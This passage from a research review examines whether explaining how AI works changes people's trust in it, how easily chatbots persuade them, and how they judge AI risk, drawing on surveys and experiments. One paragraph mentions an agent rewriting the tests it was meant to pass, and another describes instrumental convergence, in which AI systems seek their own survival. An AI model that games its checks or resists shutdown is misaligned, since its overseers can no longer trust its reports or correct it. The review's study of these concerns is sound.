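The reduction is smaller in absolute terms, at about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, because the chatbots hadn't changed most people's views much. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which way the chatbot would argue, but this gave them no clear extra protection. Trust in AI fell only 0.8 points more on a 100-point scale among people who were warned than among those who weren't, and that difference could be due to chance.

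People can therefore become harder to persuade without learning how AI works, while trusting it about as much as before. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a similar effect from telling people that an AI may have values of its own, also without explaining how AI works.

Orchinik and Rand's comparison group read nothing, so some of the difference between it and the warned group may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The chatbot also tried to persuade everyone, so the experiments can't show whether warned people would have dismissed a balanced account too. The warned group read the warning just before the conversation, but someone who tells a chatbot to manipulate its users would rarely warn them.

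These results show that the success of Fan and colleagues' game is poor evidence that teaching the mechanism helps. They don't show that the warning works better than the game, because one study measured opinions and the other measured payments and hotel choices. To find out what explaining the mechanism adds, researchers would have to give some people the warning alone and others the warning with the explanation.

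### Adding the mechanism to a warning

Zhou and colleagues did this for health questions, though they measured trust rather than persuasion. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards describing particular risks, with examples of bad answers. Two of these groups read about general risks and two about health risks. Within each pair, one group first read cards on how language models work. These cards covered the role of probability and the difficulty of tracing an answer to its sources, and connected these facts to the risks.

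Reading cards about risks lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the people who saw only the notice trusted AI more than the average reader of the cards did. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones did.

Adding an explanation of the mechanism to a warning about the risks lowered trust by a further 0.21 standard deviations, but the main test fell just short of statistical significance and a second test just reached it. The best guess is that the explanation adds a little to the warning's effect. Even this may be an overestimate, because people who got the explanation also read more cards. No group read about the mechanism without the risks, so the experiment can't show how an ordinary explainer would affect trust.

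The cards, with or without the explanation, didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Many participants concluded that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone became better at telling good health advice from bad, so the fall in trust could be either of the kinds described in the worked example. The fall varied by use. People became less comfortable with AI relative to ordinary search for medical questions and for help with impairments, but not for emotional companionship, where they preferred AI whatever they had read.

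Prior knowledge mattered too. Among people who saw only the notice, the lowest scorers on a two-question test of AI literacy trusted AI most, which fits Tully and colleagues' results. The cards narrowed this gap by lowering low scorers' trust more than high scorers'. Only high scorers became more confident about when to rely on AI. These comparisons were exploratory and used a very short test, so they need repeating. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

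Some of Zhou and colleagues' participants doubted the cards they read about how language models work because the explanation didn't match their experience. One objected that chatbots "will tell me the source sometimes", and another pointed out that they refer back to earlier messages. Both were right about the products they used. An explainer that describes only the underlying language model may lose the trust of people who use chatbots every day.

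## Whether knowing the mechanism changes views on AI risk

Many more Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. About three in ten expected equally good and bad effects, and roughly one in ten or more were unsure, so no more than about a fifth expected a positive effect. People were slightly less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and about a quarter a positive one.

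About half of the adults surveyed use chatbots, and a quarter use them every day. Adults under 30 use AI especially heavily, but they are more likely than older people to think it will harm society. Heavy use and pessimism can therefore go together, though we can't tell from a comparison of age groups how using AI affects people's views.

Learning how AI works gives people no reason to trust regulators or companies more or less, so it has no bearing on some of these worries. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten weren't confident that American companies would develop it responsibly. A lesson on the mechanism might do more for people whose idea of AI comes from films, but only about one in ten respondents named robots or science fiction as the first technology that came to mind, while about three in ten named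 chatbots.

AI may also be becoming a partisan issue. Among Democrats, 65% lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 53% of Republicans. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful gap. If this trend continues, people may start to judge explanations of AI by what their own side believes, as Kahan and colleagues think they do with climate science.

### Everyday harms and loss of control

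Pew's question about society covers everyday harms from systems already in use, such as wrong answers, lost jobs and copied art. It also covers loss of control over AI, with human extinction as the worst case. A lesson that made people worry more about one and less about the other might not change their answers.

Both sorts of worry are common. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compared a sample of the US public with 100 influential people in AI selected by Time magazine. The public sample feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people put more emphasis on regulation. The paper also lists 86 distinct fears among the public, including AI's use of energy, violations of intellectual property, and fake videos of public figures. One participant mentioned "AI impersonating the voices of loved ones". An explanation of how AI works could be relevant to the fears about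 control and copying, but it would be of little relevance to the fear of fraud using cloned voices.

### An experiment that is hard to find

A direct test would randomly assign people to an explanation of transformers or diffusion, or to other material of similar length, then ask how likely and serious they think each kind of harm is. A clear example of such a test is hard to find for either technology. The experiments on explainers covered so far mostly measured learning, trust, reliance or mind attribution. Viewers of Chen and colleagues' machine video felt more positive about language models, but people can like a technology and still think it dangerous.

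Evidence is just as lacking for image generators. The art students who believed in "stitched corpses" were hostile to AI art, but nobody taught some of them how diffusion works and then compared their views with those of the rest. Researchers running such an experiment would need to ask participants separately whether generators copy pictures and whether companies should train generators on artists' work without permission.

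In *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry, and the third-person effect* (2026), participants read health messages written by AI or by people, and later received a lesson on how AI works, on checking facts, or on resisting emotional appeals. The experiment measured the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that misinformation influences others more than themselves, rather than views on AI risk. Participants with higher AI literacy showed a stronger third-person effect.

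The gap between how much influence people think messages have on others and on themselves can't be used as a measure of risk perception. Suppose someone rates the influence of false health messages at 3 for themselves and 5 for other people, a gap of 2. The gap could grow to 3 either because they decide that other people are in more danger or because they decide that they themselves are in less.

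Without a direct test, teachers have had to rely on expectations. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) predicted that understanding AI would calm people. It traces "AI anxiety" to three mistakes: thinking about programs and forgetting the humans involved, confusing the autonomy of programs with that of people, and misunderstanding how technology develops. This reasoning applies the deficit model to fear by attributing it to misunderstanding. The second mistake is harder to call a mistake now that companies sell agents that act with little supervision.

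*Empowering Adults with AI Literacy* (Cao, Lee and Peng, 2025) has a different aim, which its subtitle describes as using short videos to "harness fear for critical thinking". A lesson could meet that aim even if people were just as worried afterwards, as long as they got better at judging what to worry about.

### A course for the public

The closest evidence from actual teaching comes from AI in Everyday Life, a free online course that researchers at the Open University of Cyprus ran from April to June 2025. *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, describes eight units with short video lectures, weekly live sessions, quizzes and assignments. The lectures explained machine learning and introduced transformers, then showed how AI handles images, language, search and personal recommendations.

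Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished. They rated 20 statements about AI on a five-point scale before and after the course. Their average agreement with the 12 positive statements, such as "AI is exciting", rose from 3.79 to 3.87. That is a small change:

(3.871 − 3.793) / 0.454 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations

Agreement with the eight negative statements hardly changed, going from 2.73 to 2.76. Learners therefore became slightly more enthusiastic about AI without becoming less worried. Their greater agreement with the positive statements does not show that the course reassured them, because people can be excited about AI without thinking it is safe.

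Agreement with one negative statement, "Organizations use AI unethically", did rise, from 3.66 to 3.81. This could be chance, because Kasinidou and colleagues tested each of the eight statements separately. If nothing had changed and the answers were unrelated, at least one test would still appear to show a change about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). A real increase is plausible, though, because a whole unit covered bias, trustworthy AI and European law, and the lectures on images and search returned to ethical problems. If the increase is real, those lessons probably contributed more to it than the ones on how AI works.

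There was no comparison group, so the course's effect can't be separated from the effects of two months of AI news and everyday practice with AI. Nobody knows how the views of the 174 people who dropped out changed, either. If they had become less positive by the same 0.08 points, the average for everyone who registered would not have changed.

The people who finished were also unusual. Almost four in five had a master's degree or a doctorate, and they had chosen to spend their spring learning about AI, which they already liked. A course like this might affect people who fear AI quite differently, but few of them are likely to sign up.

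### When a chatbot talks nonsense

Knowing how an AI system works might matter most when the system does something strange. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced meaningless replies, then interviewed them. Participants who had a background in computer science or had regularly used language models took the replies for errors, while novices thought the model was acting on its own.

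After the nonsense, participants abruptly stopped seeing ChatGPT as soothing and polite, and saw it as either an obscure alien or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, summarise that experienced users went back to thinking of it as a machine and carried on, while the novices' interpretation led to a general fear of AI.

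Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation for such replies, because one badly chosen token can make the rest of a reply increasingly incoherent. Someone who knows this can explain the replies without assuming a hidden purpose, so the theory of Epley and his colleagues would predict the same difference.

However, the interviews don't show that an explanation would have prevented the fear. Regular users also saw errors, and in the Searchlight survey they were no better than anyone else at explaining how a chatbot produces its replies. They may have seen enough bad answers to stop being alarmed by them. The participants with a computer science background had presumably seen plenty of software fail as well. Watching a chatbot make harmless mistakes might therefore reassure a novice as much as a lesson on probabilities would.

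People may keep using a chatbot after it fails. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT, and found that its apologies were the strongest predictor of a student returning the following week. But they measured how much students used it, and a student can return to a chatbot that makes them uneasy.

People are also not always right to be reassured when an AI's behavior is called an "error". A garbled reply from an old chatbot is probably just a malfunction. But an agent that rewrites the tests it was supposed to pass may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, and its developers have good reason to worry about what else it has learned. A novice would be wrong to see malice in this behavior, but it is also a misunderstanding to dismiss it as a glitch.

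### Do people who know more worry less?

In one survey, students with technical training were more worried about AI than other students on some questions and no different on others, which suggests that understanding the technology doesn't calm people. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, most of them on computing courses at one private American university, how concerned they were about 12 named risks. The students then read descriptions of ten uses of AI that didn't mention what might go wrong, and rated how risky each use was and how willing they would be to adopt it.

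The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The first row is calculated from the published ratings for each risk.

| What students rated | Computer science (48) | Data science (68) | Other subjects (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 named risks | 3.98 | 3.69 | 3.15 |
| Autonomous weapons, as a named risk | 4.08 | 3.99 | 2.74 |
| Drones that respond to threats automatically | 3.54 | 3.32 | 3.61 |
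| A home assistant that learns people's habits | 3.13 | 3.34 | 2.22 |
| AI surveillance of public places | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.74 |

Students on the technical courses were more concerned about the named risks. Across the ten uses of AI, the three groups saw about the same amount of risk, but the technical students were more willing to adopt the systems. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation" and suggest that familiarity makes people overconfident.

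The ratings do not fully support that claim. Nobody knows the correct rating for a home assistant, so the technical students may have judged these systems about right. They may also have seen more benefit in the systems, which would make them more willing to adopt one without underestimating its dangers. In the last two rows of the table, technical students were more wary of the home assistant but less wary of surveillance, so describing them as simply more or less worried would be misleading. The group from other subjects was also small, and the researchers recruited it by asking participants to pass the survey on to people they knew.

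Although the paper discusses education, it reports a single survey and did not test the effects of teaching. Students who worry about AI may choose to study it, and computing courses often include classes on ethics as well as on algorithms.

Knowing how AI works evidently doesn't lead experts to a single view of its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. All of them knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, and most knew far more than any popular explainer teaches. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, while the rest were neutral or disagreed. But more than three-quarters thought that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

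Field found that experts' views on risk were linked to a different kind of knowledge, familiarity with the ideas that safety researchers use. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same intermediate goals, including their own survival. Only 21% of the experts knew this idea well or fairly well. The better they knew it, the less they tended to agree that the risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

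*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as showing that experts disagree partly because their exposure to safety arguments differs. Field's correlation between knowing safety terms and worrying about AI risk can't establish that, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers, who know the terms from their jobs, made up about 9% of the sample. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 and academics averaged 3.27, so a few people who entered the field because they were worried could account for much of the correlation. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

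Field also ran a small experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Participants read one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance.

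Field takes the result as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews that resist change. It might equally reflect the size of the experiment. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only a very large difference:

2.8 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.84 standard deviations

Adjusting for people's earlier answers makes a test more sensitive, but the test could still easily have missed an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation from a short text on experts' views.

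Comparisons of experts with the public, such as Pew's in 2025, are even less informative about the effects of teaching people how AI works. Experts also differ from other people in their income, education, colleagues and stake in the success of AI. An hour with an explainer gives a nurse or a bus driver a little of an AI engineer's knowledge but doesn't change these other differences. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) lists news coverage, personal experience and political ideology among the influences on public opinion. If engineers are less worried, their knowledge may have reassured them, or people who were never worried may be more likely to become engineers.

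### Presenting the risks directly

People do change their estimates of AI risk when someone argues with them about the danger itself. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same survey before and after the event.

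Respondents twice estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

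| How much people had already heard about the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, which makes sense if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people, so it is weak evidence for any explanation. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more receptive to some of the counterarguments. One of these was about the mechanism. Kestin had asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

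The event had no comparison group, although outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds in an hour. A bigger concern is that people who had just heard Soares, a co-author of the study, argue for a high number may have felt some pressure to give one, even anonymously. The audience was already far more worried than most people, and nobody surveyed them again a month later. Their average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, much as people often felt better informed after an explainer.

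Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings distract people from everyday harms, as critics of talk about extinction often claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three larger online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants who read dramatic warnings about the future remained highly concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

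These results are awkward for Bender and Hanna, who regard predictions of doom as a distraction. But their complaint is partly about how politicians and journalists spend their time, which an experiment on individual readers can't settle. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore overstates the results when it treats them as disproving the claim, since readers can stay worried about bias even while a parliament spends its only hearing of the year on extinction.

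How people respond to a warning about AI depends partly on which danger it describes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when a message describes harms in people's own lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in such a scenario. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group with an interest in finding effective messages.

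These messages don't need to explain how AI works, and each makes fairly clear what its audience should worry about, so their effects are a poor guide to how a plain explanation of transformers would affect people.
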